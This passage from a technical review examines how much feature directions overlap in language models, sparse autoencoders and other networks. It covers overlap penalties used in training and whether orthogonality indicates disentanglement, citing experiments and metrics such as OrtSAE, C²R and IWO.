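|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

Every model in the group has more overlap than random directions would. The ratio of measured to random overlap tends to be higher in wider models. It is between 1.4 and 2.1 for models with a width of 3,072 or less, and between 2.0 and 4.5 for those with a width of 7,168 or more. Extra width would lower ε by itself, and in the wider models ε falls by less than that effect predicts. This weighs against Guha's suggestion that larger models may be trading capacity for tighter orthogonality. The drop may be smaller because wider models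 represent more relationships between tokens, which would widen the distribution of cosines.

Guha then uses ε to estimate how many nearly orthogonal directions a model could hold. The estimate comes from packing up to 32,000 vectors numerically, recording the largest cosine in each set, and fitting the formula

k = d · exp(dε²/1.293).

For Llama 2 7B, a version with four fitted constants gives about 40 million directions, while the simpler formula above gives about 2 billion. Both match the packing data closely, so the gap comes from extending them far beyond the 32,000 vectors that Guha tested. Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable because a small change in ε changes them by orders of magnitude. He recommends using the numbers only to compare models.

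The threshold also doesn't match the ε in the formula. The formula describes sets in which no pair exceeds ε, so its ε is a coherence, while the measured ε is a point on the distribution of cosines that some pairs always exceed. If the cosines were normally distributed, about 2.3 percent of pairs would exceed it in any model, or about 12 million pairs for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B. The embeddings therefore don't satisfy the condition that the capacity estimate assumes.

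The larger assumption is that token embeddings can stand in for features in general. Guha argues that embeddings and features occupy the same space and that every layer reads from it with dot products, so overlap between directions is equally harmful to both. This is plausible, but Guha presents it as a hypothesis and notes that normalisation between layers could change the constraints.

Guha finds that in untied models, a token's embedding and the vector that scores it as an output are largely orthogonal, and that the two sets of vectors have noticeably different distributions of cosines. These differences make it hard to assume that features in the middle layers resemble either set. Guha proposes measuring overlap in those layers directly, which would be a much better test.

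### Overlap, width and loss

Liu and colleagues measured the other token matrix, which scores possible next tokens, to find out whether overlap helps explain why larger language models make better predictions. They started with small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues.

Interference adds a squared error proportional to the squared overlap between features, which averages about 1/d when features far outnumber the d dimensions. Liu and colleagues therefore expected the loss from interference to halve when the width d doubles.

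Liu and colleagues trained small networks on 10,240 features with three different patterns of feature frequency, and fitted the loss to a power of the width. When the networks represented all the features, the loss was nearly inversely proportional to the width, with fitted exponents of −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89. When the networks represented only the most common features, the relationship between loss and width depended heavily on how quickly the frequencies fell off.

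In networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, the more common features tended to get vectors longer than 1, and the mean squared overlap of these vectors was close to the Welch bound, the minimum possible. Rarer features got shorter vectors and overlapped more, in some cases so much that extra width barely helped.

The absolute cosines of the common features mostly varied less than those of random vectors, and in the best possible arrangement they would all be equal. This is stronger evidence of organisation than being close to the minimum, since random vectors are also close to it. The pattern of lower variation weakened when some features were much more frequent than others.

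For real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They computed the overlaps between the normalised rows of the output matrix in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/d. The data were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line.

Guha's measurements help show how much "roughly" can cover. For any set of cosines, q is at least ε²/5 when ε is the mean plus two standard deviations. Qwen2.5 0.5B has a width of 896 and an ε of 0.36, so its q is at least 0.026, about 23 times the random value of 1/896. This model uses the same matrix for embeddings and outputs, so the figure should apply to both studies. For the 1.5B and 3B models, q is at least 21 and 18 times the random value, respectively. Overlaps in these models may still shrink as width grows, but they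 are far above the Welch bound.

The researchers also recorded the average and the variance of the absolute cosines. Dividing the squared average by q would show whether the output vectors are arranged more evenly than random ones, for which the ratio is 0.64. The plotted mean squares can't show this. Adding the same vector to every row of an untied output matrix changes these cosines but not the model's predictions, so the measurement would be worth repeating after centring the rows.

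To connect overlap with loss in real models, Liu and colleagues expanded the usual training loss for small overlaps. They argue that the main term that depends on width is proportional to the squared overlaps, so the loss should again fall as 1/d. They measured the loss of the models on four text datasets and fitted

loss = C/d^α + constant,

with the same C and α for all models and a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The constants allow for the uncertainty in language that no model can remove. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

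In a follow-up paper, *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) narrow the conditions under which the prediction holds. They trained small networks on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Below a critical width, some features had vectors of almost zero length, even though all features were equally important, and the loss fell only slowly as width increased. Above it, the networks represented every feature and the loss fell approximately as 1/d. The critical width grows nearly in proportion to the number of active features.

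Normalising the columns would hide this difference, and the cosines might look the same above and below the critical width. Anyone measuring overlap in this kind of network should therefore report the lengths of the vectors too. Liu and colleagues checked the lengths for the language models and found no output vectors of zero length.

The agreement between the two exponents is still weak evidence that overlap determines a language model's loss. Squared overlaps also fall as 1/d for random vectors, so almost any explanation in which loss is inversely proportional to width would fit equally well. Wider models are also deeper, and in the families that Liu and colleagues studied, parameter count grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a fit against width also captures the effects of everything else that grows with width. They acknowledge that depth must contribute to the loss, and suggest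 that its contribution may shrink at a similar rate.

In the small networks, adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights, changed the representation without changing the width. Among networks of the same width, those that represented more features, and therefore had more overlap, had a lower loss. More superposition helped because the overlaps added less error than leaving features out would have.

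The language models don't allow such a comparison, because researchers downloaded them after training and no two differ only in how much their directions overlap. The SAE dictionaries have the same problem. An archetypal SAE and a TopK SAE differ in how they choose their columns as well as in how much those columns overlap. Testing whether overlap itself does harm requires training networks that are identical except for their amount of overlap.

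## Training runs that penalise overlap

Researchers can change overlap directly by adding a penalty on it to the training loss and varying the penalty's strength, which they have done mainly with SAEs. The penalties reliably lower the cosines between features, and several also improve results on tests that don't involve cosines. However, larger drops in overlap often don't bring larger improvements.

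### A bound on the side effects of an intervention

Miller and colleagues wanted to change one concept in a language model without disturbing the others. Their theorem shows why q should matter for such edits. As in the first section, the feature strengths are z, the activation vector is Dz, and reading every feature with a dot product gives Gz. Suppose the correct output scores are Az for some matrix A, but the model applies A to the readings and gets AGz. Softmax turns both sets of scores into probabilities.

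Now raise one feature's strength by δ. Let Y be the correct probabilities after this change and Ŷ the model's. If all feature directions have length one, then on average over the k features,

E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ²(k − 1)q.

- E‖Y − Ŷ‖² is the expected squared distance between the correct probabilities and the model's.
- ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, so it measures how strongly the output can respond to the features.
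- E‖(G − I)z‖² is the interference among features that were already active. It is there even if δ is zero.
- δ²(k − 1)q is the total squared disturbance that the intervention adds to the other features' readings.

The proof starts from the difference between the two sets of scores, which is A(G − I) times the new strengths. Softmax probabilities change by at most half as much as the scores, so squaring gives a factor of ¼. Separating the old strengths from the added δ can double that factor, which gives the ½ in both terms.

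This upper limit is very loose for a real SAE. With 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the Welch bound makes (k − 1)q at least 27.4. For δ = 1, the last term is then at least 13.7‖A‖². The squared distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the limit is uninformative unless ‖A‖ is below about 0.4. The theorem also leaves out the SAE's encoder, which keeps only the strongest readings and may remove much of the interference.

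Miller and colleagues checked the direction of the effect in a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions. They compared dictionaries with a q of 0.071, 0.138 (random directions) and 0.855. A low q reduced the mismatch, although the actual values were well below the limits.

### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment further trained an existing SAE on maths problems, placing it after layer 13 of the model's 26. The loss was the relative reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of squared inner products between pairs of decoder columns. For unit-length columns, this sum is q times the number of pairs. Each step sampled 1,024 columns, for which random directions would give a sum of about 227. At the strongest setting, λ = 10⁻⁴, the penalty would then add about 0.02 to the loss. For comparison, the reconstruction error equals 1 when the SAE outputs only zeros.

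They trained four SAEs, one each at λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They then froze each decoder and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place, so that the model could adapt to the new directions. Overlap fell each time λ increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, did not differ significantly between the four models.

To test interventions, they found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems with male characters. For each problem and name, they switched off the name's feature and inserted each of the other 11 in turn at a strength of 200, which gave 3,960 examples. Ideally, the model would solve the problem as before but use the new name. Accuracy was similar at every λ, between 60 and 66 percent across all the settings tried. The old name almost always disappeared, with or without a penalty. The new name appeared in 62.2 percent of solutions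 without a penalty and 74.9 percent with the strongest penalty.

Other results were less favourable. In the table, text preserved (ROUGE-L recall) is the share of the original solution that remains in the same order. Feature change (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the mix of active features shifts, and a lower value is better. The animal and place tests used fewer problems.

| Measure | λ = 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
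|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: new name appears | 62.2% | in between | in between | 74.9% |
| Names: text preserved | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Names: feature change | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Animals: correct answer | 62.8% | 66.6% | 65.6% | 72.5% |
| Animals: new animal appears | 90.6% | 91.2% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Places: correct answer | 91.4% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Places: new place appears | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 56.4% |

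On the name problems, the two weaker penalties preserved less text and changed the features more than training without a penalty did. At all eight insertion strengths tested, new places appeared less often with the strongest penalty than with none. Miller and colleagues note that a solution often has no reason to repeat the place, which explains why the rates are low but not why the penalty lowered them. For animals, the benefit depended on the insertion strength. At a strength of 10, the new animal appeared in 49 percent of solutions with the strongest penalty and 65 percent without one.

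The strongest penalty also reduced the number of features the SAE used by about a third. The remaining features were about as easy to interpret as before. A language model asked to match a feature's description to one of five text snippets succeeded 37 to 47 percent of the time, with no significant difference between penalties.

A repeat on Llama 3.2 1B, with a smaller SAE and 180 examples, supports the main finding. New names appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties also removed the old name more reliably.

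The insertion test is fairly good evidence that penalised training makes names easier to insert, because it doesn't use the decoder's cosines. It is weaker evidence that lower overlap is the reason. Only one SAE was trained per penalty on Gemma, so the error bars reflect the choice of examples, not variation between training runs. The 3,960 examples also reuse the same 12 features and 30 problems. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the name has no effect on the answer, so keeping accuracy steady may not be hard. It would help to check whether the names whose cosines fell most were the ones that became easier to insert.

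### OrtSAE: penalising the nearest neighbour

Other researchers penalise overlap to get better features. According to *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), Till argued in 2024 that an SAE without near-orthogonality may miss the true features, because any activation vector can be split in infinitely many ways.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) targets two faults in SAEs. The first is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a "starts with E" latent might fire on every such word except "elephant", where the "elephant" latent fires instead. The second is composition, in which an SAE learns one latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for "red" and "square". Both faults let the SAE activate one latent instead of two, and both should produce latents with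 similar directions.

At each training step, their method divides the latents at random into chunks of 8,192. It finds each latent's largest cosine with any other latent in its chunk, squares it, and averages the results. Working in chunks keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of latents. This penalty depends only on each latent's closest neighbour in the chunk, unlike the one Miller and colleagues use. It also uses signed cosines, so it does not push apart latents that point in opposite directions.

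The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 70 latents active per input, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65 percent and composition by 15 percent compared with ordinary SAEs, and found 9 percent more distinct features. It explained slightly less of the variance than BatchTopK. It did 6 percent better on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off selected latents removes an unwanted association, and about as well on the other practical tests.

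Korznikov and colleagues also report that the mean maximum cosine was 2.7 times lower than for BatchTopK, but the training penalty is almost the same quantity, so this mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The composition score isn't fully independent of the penalty either. It comes from a second SAE that reconstructs the decoder columns from a smaller set of directions, which should be harder when the columns are closer to orthogonal. Absorption is a better test because it depends largely on when latents fire.

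### C²R: taking activity into account

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises similar latents more the more active they are. For each latent, the method finds the nearest neighbour in the decoder and squares the cosine between them, counting negative cosines as zero. It then multiplies the result by the sum of the two latents' norms. A latent's norm is the square root of its summed squared activations over a batch of inputs.

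An example shows why the norms help. Suppose "animal" is present at strength 1 on 100 inputs, and an orthogonal feature for "elephant" is also present at strength 1 on four of them. Correct latents have norms of √100 = 10 and √4 = 2, which total 12. If a combined "elephant" latent replaces both on those four inputs, it fires at strength √2 and the "animal" latent fires on only the other 96. The norms are then 9.80 and 2.83, and their total rises to 12.63.

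Absorption therefore increases this sum, whereas ordinary sparsity penalties encourage absorption because it reduces the number of activations from 104 to 100. Absorption also raises the cosine factor, from 0 for the correct latents to 0.5 for the absorbed ones, whose cosine is 0.71.

The next table compares SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs arrange latents in nested groups that must each reconstruct the activations, which encourages the smaller groups to learn general features, and they have no overlap penalty. The cosine, absorption and output scores are averages over five training runs. The output score measures how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

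| SAE | Mean maximum cosine | Absorption | Output score | Spurious correlation removal | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.90% |

Both penalties more than halved absorption with little effect on the output score, and their 95 percent confidence intervals for absorption overlap. Jin and colleagues use the mean maximum cosine as their composition score, so here too both methods do well on a measure close to what they were trained to reduce. Random directions would score about 0.09. C²R reached 0.078 in SAEs trained on layer 20, so its columns were, on average, farther from their nearest neighbours than random ones would be.

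Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption and the best score for removing spurious correlations, even though their mean maximum cosine was nearly twice OrtSAE's. They also did best on a test of how precisely an intervention affects one target, scoring 0.037, compared with 0.023 for C²R, 0.006 for OrtSAE and 0.0045 for BatchTopK. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing one attribute of an entity leaves the others unchanged, C²R did about as well as BatchTopK.

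Two further results suggest that cosines and absorption are only weakly related. With a weaker C²R penalty, the mean maximum cosine was 0.168, slightly lower than in the Matryoshka SAEs, but absorption was 0.135, nearly four times as high. When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026 while the mean maximum cosine rose to 0.57, and reconstruction got worse. Strengthening the standard C²R penalty lowered both cosines and absorption, so reducing overlap may be one way to reduce absorption, but it isn't the only one.

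The penalties also differ in how many latents they leave dead, or unused. OrtSAE had far more dead latents than the other designs, and the strongest penalty in the name experiment had a similar effect. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports that an orthogonality penalty greatly reduced the number of dead latents. That penalty acts on the overlap between one latent's encoder vector and another's decoder vector. This overlap is arguably closer to what matters for interventions, because an SAE reads features with its encoder.

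### Separating concept vectors after training

Cosines can also be lowered without changing the network. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) did this for concept activation vectors, which are directions estimated from examples with and without a labelled concept. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often occur together, so their vectors point in similar directions. The researchers re-estimated all the vectors together, adding a penalty of α times the squared difference between the cosine matrix and the identity.

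The vectors for 40 concepts in two image classifiers became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 rounds of training. On average, they distinguished images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before, though some improved ("pale skin" the most) and others got worse ("young" the most). Average performance rose slightly with small values of α and dropped sharply with very large ones. Any set of orthogonal directions, including random ones, would satisfy the penalty alone.

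The researchers also ran two tests that don't depend on the cosines. In an image generator, adding the original "necktie" vector to a face also added a moustache and glasses, while the new vector mostly added the tie. They showed this only for example images.

In a second, quantitative test, they added a timestamp to 40 percent of the photographs of blond-haired people and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added white boxes, more often to images with a timestamp. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier slightly less dependent on the shortcut but lowered its accuracy on normal images. When they removed the new vector instead, the classifier did well on images with and without timestamps.

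These results support orthogonalising vectors for steering. But the low cosines provide no evidence about how the classifier represents beards and neckties, because Erogullari and colleagues changed only the vectors and chose them to be orthogonal.

### Cases where orthogonality and usefulness came apart

Nazarenko, Lidzhiev and Tarakanov (2026), in *PIEFS*, train a set of small networks that each turn an input into one number. They penalise the Gram error, the squared difference between the identity and the Gram matrix of these outputs over the data. A second penalty, based on an energy used in the physics of diffusion, keeps the outputs smooth. One version measures smoothness in the usual way, and another learns to stretch or shrink the input directions when measuring it.

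The researchers trained both versions without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to the outputs. Two Moons is an artificial dataset with two curved classes, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 inputs were features from another image network.

| Dataset | Gram error, fixed | Accuracy, fixed | Gram error, learned | Accuracy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moons | 1.84 | 99.95% | 0.04 | 80.8% |
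| MNIST | 0.22 | 89.9% | 0.12 | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 79.8% | 0.10 | 70.9% |

The learned version was closer to orthogonal on all three datasets but much less accurate. Nazarenko and colleagues explain that it could reduce the smoothness penalty by stretching the directions to extremes, after which training mainly improved orthogonality instead of learning useful content. Discouraging extreme stretching restored some of the accuracy. Orthogonality itself may not have caused the loss of accuracy, but a low Gram error did not indicate that loss. When the researchers included labels in training, accuracy was high regardless of the Gram error.

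In the second case, a penalty changed a part of the geometry that it did not directly target. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied skin-lesion classifiers with one branch for the lesion and another for its context. Tran compared 13 training runs in which a penalty on overlap between the branches was set to a strength of 0, 1 or 5. For the 16-dimensional lesion representation, the condition number is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance within diagnostic classes divided by the smallest, and it would be 1 if the variation were equal in every direction. It rose from 75.5 at strength 0 to 560 at strength 1 and 5,330 at strength 5.

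Penalising overlap between the branches was therefore associated with much less even variation inside one of them. However, the condition number is very sensitive to a single small eigenvalue. If 15 eigenvalues were 1 and the last were 1/5,330, the condition number would be 5,330, but the stable rank would still be about 15 out of 16. Four other measures of the geometry showed no significant trend.

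Tran also tested whether distances in this space could identify images from a different dataset. The AUROC stayed near 0.40 at every penalty strength, below the 0.5 expected by chance, although classifiers trained on the same representations reached 0.72 to 0.81. The penalty didn't cause this failure, because the AUROC was just as low without it. In all 13 runs, another part of the training was designed to make the two datasets indistinguishable. Tran shows that a large change in geometry need not improve a method that relies on geometry.

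### How a penalised score loses its value as evidence

A low cosine score is evidence that an SAE is good only if good SAEs get low scores more often than bad ones. Suppose that under ordinary training, 80 percent of good SAEs and 20 percent of bad ones score below some threshold. A score below the threshold then quadruples the odds that an SAE is good. If a penalty on overlap pushes 99 percent of both groups below the threshold, a low score leaves the odds unchanged. The penalty may have made more of the SAEs good, but the scores alone can't establish that.

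For the same reason, the decoder cosine used earlier to help choose L0 may no longer be useful for this in an SAE trained to minimise that cosine. Overlap normally rises when features are mixed, but a penalty could suppress this rise without separating the features.

Measures of overlap that the penalty does not target remain more informative than those it does. OrtSAE's mean maximum cosine of 0.104 is slightly above the random value of 0.09. The stable rank could be close to its random value of about 1,600 if the excess comes from scattered pairs of similar latents, but it would be only about 60 if the excess comes from one weak direction that all the latents share. Computing the stable rank would take little time and would show whether the penalty had spread the latents out or just separated the closest neighbours.

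The strongest evidence comes from tests that don't use cosines, such as inserting a name or removing a timestamp. But a penalty can change more than overlap, including how many latents stay active. One way to isolate the effect of overlap would be to penalise a random half of an SAE's latents, then compare interventions on the two halves.

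## Does orthogonality indicate disentanglement?

Orthogonal directions can mix the underlying factors in the data, and overlapping directions can represent separate factors correctly. Low overlap is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has separated those factors, though researchers often treat it as one. The inference also depends on whether disentanglement means a direction per factor (the weak sense) or a coordinate per factor (the strict sense).

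### Orthogonal directions that mix the factors

Suppose colour and size are independent, each equals −1 or 1 with equal probability, and each has its own unit. The 45-degree rotation from the first section turns the two units into 0.71 × (colour − size) and 0.71 × (colour + size). The directions are still orthogonal and the units are still uncorrelated, so every overlap metric still gives a perfect score.

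Standard disentanglement scores do detect the rotation, because they examine one coordinate at a time and use the true factors as labels. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) gives formulas for two common ones:

- DCI disentanglement: train a model to predict each factor from the coordinates, and record how much it relies on each coordinate. A coordinate scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The final score is a weighted average over coordinates.
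- Mutual information gap (MIG): for each factor, find the two coordinates that carry the most information about it. Subtract the smaller amount from the larger, divide by the factor's entropy, and average over factors.

Both scores are 1 before the rotation. Afterwards, each unit is equally informative about colour and size, so both scores fall to 0.

The rotation loses no information, so a linear classifier can still recover colour by adding the two units and multiplying by 0.71. But anyone interpreting the units one at a time will not find a unit for colour.

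A second example is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions along which the data's coordinates are always uncorrelated. Suppose colour and size have equal variance and a slight positive correlation, and a separate unit encodes each. The principal directions then lie at 45 degrees to the units, so PCA turns a strictly disentangled representation into a fully mixed one.

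Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, prove that PCA recovers the true factors if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and already lie along orthogonal directions. They also tested PCA on four types of variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses each image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. All four types were designed to give each factor its own coordinate. The images showed simple 3D shapes, and in each test one pair of factors was correlated, such as floor colour and background colour. Replacing the VAE's coordinates with principal components lowered the DCI score by 5 to 75 percent across all 12 combinations of VAE type and correlated pair.

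The coordinates of these VAEs were partly aligned with the factors before PCA disrupted that alignment. In a classifier trained on similar images without correlated factors, PCA raised the DCI score from 0.29 to 0.34. Independent component analysis (ICA), which estimates statistically independent coordinates and does not need orthogonal directions, raised it to 0.65.

### What uncorrelated coordinates guarantee

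The rotated units in the colour and size example are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. If colour and size had been Gaussian with equal variances, the rotated units would have been independent, because jointly Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent.

In *VNE*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023) use this fact in a theorem about von Neumann entropy. They scale each input's activation vector to length one and compute the entropy of the eigenvalues of XᵀX/N, where N is the number of inputs. The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank described earlier. The entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal, in which case no two units overlap. If the activations are also jointly Gaussian with mean zero and equal variances, the units are independent, which is how Kim and colleagues define disentanglement.

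Independent units may still mix factors. If colour and size are independent Gaussian factors with equal variances, their values form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. After a 45-degree rotation, the two units are independent of each other, but each contains equal amounts of colour and size.

ICA, by contrast, requires that at most one factor be Gaussian. Leemann and colleagues show that if the factors are also independent, any invertible linear transformation that produces independent coordinates recovers them, up to order and scale. The Gaussian assumption lets us infer independence from zero correlation, but it also prevents us from telling which independent coordinates are the true factors.

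Real activations often violate the theorem's assumptions. Kim and colleagues checked the result on ReLU outputs, which cannot have a mean of zero unless they are always zero. Raising the entropy during training still reduced the cosines between units, but its effect on performance depended on the task. Higher entropy helped all six methods they tested for learning new classes from a few examples. For classifying images from unfamiliar sources, lower entropy was better on all four datasets, and on one it raised accuracy from 45.4 to 50.6 percent.

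Other constraints can favour one factor per unit. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, study the effect of requiring nonnegative activity and keeping total activity low. In the colour and size example, a unit that encodes one factor needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, while a rotated unit needs 1.41. The rotation therefore raises the average squared activity, summed over both units, from 4 to 6.

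They prove that this holds more generally for linear representations of independent factors with the same variance and range. Among nonnegative representations with a fixed total variance, each unit encodes at most one factor in those with the lowest average squared activity. In their small trained networks, removing the nonnegativity constraint, the activity penalty or the weight penalty led to units that mixed factors.

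Factors can also be identified through a different kind of orthogonality, between their effects on the image. Leemann and colleagues consider how a small change in each factor alters the image. If the changes for different factors are orthogonal, and their relative sizes vary from one image to another, the factors are recoverable even when they are correlated. A stricter condition, in which each factor affects different pixels, gave the best DCI score in 11 of the 12 VAE comparisons. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) also reports that a penalty encouraging orthogonal effects restored strong disentanglement in models that lacked it.

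These results do not apply to the columns of an SAE dictionary. Each column is the change in the activation vector per unit of feature strength, which is the same for every input. The relative sizes of these changes therefore never vary, so the extra condition is not met and the rotation problem remains.

### Separate factors with overlapping directions

Height and weight are separate factors, but they are correlated in most populations. If a network gives each its own unit, the correlation between the units will match the correlation in the data. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) counts such a representation as perfectly disentangled, because each unit depends only on its own factor. If height and weight are standardised and have a correlation of 0.7, one way to remove it is to replace weight with weight − 0.7 × height, but the new unit then depends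 on both factors.

Correlated data can also make orthogonal directions appear to overlap. One can estimate a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Suppose beards lie along (1, 0) and neckties along (0, 1), and each appears in half of all photographs. Neckties appear in 70 percent of photographs with beards and 30 percent of those without. The estimated directions are then (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), which have a cosine of 0.69 even though the true directions are perpendicular.

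Erogullari and colleagues plot the correlations between concepts in celebrity photographs next to the cosines between the concepts' estimated vectors. This comparison alone can't establish whether the overlap is in the network or comes from the estimation. Interventions can help. In their test, the corrected necktie vector mostly added only a tie.

Hierarchical concepts are harder to judge because some overlap may be correct. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes a condition that it credits to Park and colleagues, under which making a concept more specific should not interfere with the broader concept. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's should therefore be orthogonal to the parent:

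(v_child − v_parent)ᵀ v_parent = 0.

For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "dog" (1, 1, 0) and "cat" (1, 0, 1). Changing "dog" to "cat" doesn't change the animal component, but "dog" has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "cat". *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar values in trained models, where parent and child vectors had an average cosine of about 0.72 and the difference between them was nearly orthogonal to the parent.

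An SAE could represent the same three concepts with the orthogonal columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), activating the "animal" latent together with the "dog" or "cat" latent. The overlap score therefore depends on whether the "dog" column represents the whole concept or only what distinguishes dogs from other animals. A cosine of 0.71 could also indicate absorption, as in the earlier elephant example. To find out, researchers need to check whether the "animal" latent still activates on dogs.

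The hierarchical pattern does not always hold. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested it on mathematical concepts in two language models, after centring and whitening the activations. The cosine between a parent and the child-minus-parent difference was about −0.67, whereas the pattern requires 0. With a random, unrelated concept in place of the parent, it was −0.70. The cosine would be −0.71 if the parent and child vectors were orthogonal and equal in length, so they were nearly orthogonal. A low overlap score here would mean that the vectors had failed to capture a known relationship.

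Where the pattern appears, word co-occurrence may be enough to produce it, without a special mechanism for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found the same parent–child orthogonality in vectors built only from statistics about which words occur together. Replacing the true parents with shuffled ones removed the pattern, so it does reflect the hierarchy.

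### Measuring orthogonality between factors

*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (Geyer, Torcinovich et al., 2024) argues that disentanglement metrics such as DCI and MIG give low scores to many useful representations because these metrics require factors to line up with coordinates. It proposes Importance-Weighted Orthogonality (IWO), which measures whether the factors occupy orthogonal subspaces, regardless of how they align with the coordinates.

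The method first finds the directions that matter for each factor:

1. Start with the full representation and train a linear map that removes one dimension at a time until only one is left.
2. At every stage, train a small nonlinear network to predict the factor from the remaining dimensions. Training the maps and networks together makes each map discard the dimension that matters least.
3. Give each discarded dimension an importance based on how much its removal increases the prediction error. The last remaining dimension gets an importance based on how much better it predicts the factor than a constant guess does.
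4. Convert the dimensions into perpendicular unit vectors.

Suppose one factor has directions bₗ with importances αₗ, and another has directions cₘ with importances βₘ. Their score is

IWO = 1 − Σₗ Σₘ √(αₗβₘ) (bₗ · cₘ)².

If each factor needs only one direction and is perfectly predictable, the IWO of two factors is 1 minus the squared cosine between their directions. Averaged over all pairs, it is 1 − q, where q is the squared Gram correlation of the factor directions. Unlike q for an SAE decoder, IWO requires labels for the true factors.

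Geyer and colleagues tested IWO on artificial data with five factors, each occupying its own two dimensions. A random rotation lowered the DCI disentanglement score from 0.99 to 0.21, while IWO stayed at 0.98. They then trained 2,160 VAEs of six types on six image datasets and measured how well three kinds of model could predict the true factors from each representation. The table shows the reported correlations between each score and prediction performance, averaged over the six VAE types.

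| Prediction model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | IWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

A random forest splits on one coordinate at a time, so it performs better when factors line up with coordinates. Logistic regression and multilayer perceptrons can combine coordinates, so their performance depends less on this alignment. Some results differ from the averages. For the multilayer perceptron, the correlation between IWO and performance was −0.28 for one VAE type and −0.25 for one dataset.

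The comparison also favors IWO because its score partly measures predictability, which is also what the test measures. When a factor is not fully predictable, the method spreads the remaining prediction error equally over all dimensions as extra importance, so two factors that are impossible to predict get an IWO of 0. DCI reports predictability as a separate number. Geyer and colleagues made this adjustment so that poorly encoded factors would not score well, which is reasonable, but some of the correlation may come from it. Repeating the comparison without the adjustment would show how much orthogonality contributes.

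Any symmetric score, such as IWO, also gives a single value for both directions, so it cannot show whether disentanglement holds in only one. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found that one concept's subspace could be disentangled from another concept without the reverse being true. The result depended on the subspace estimation method and the number of classes in each concept.

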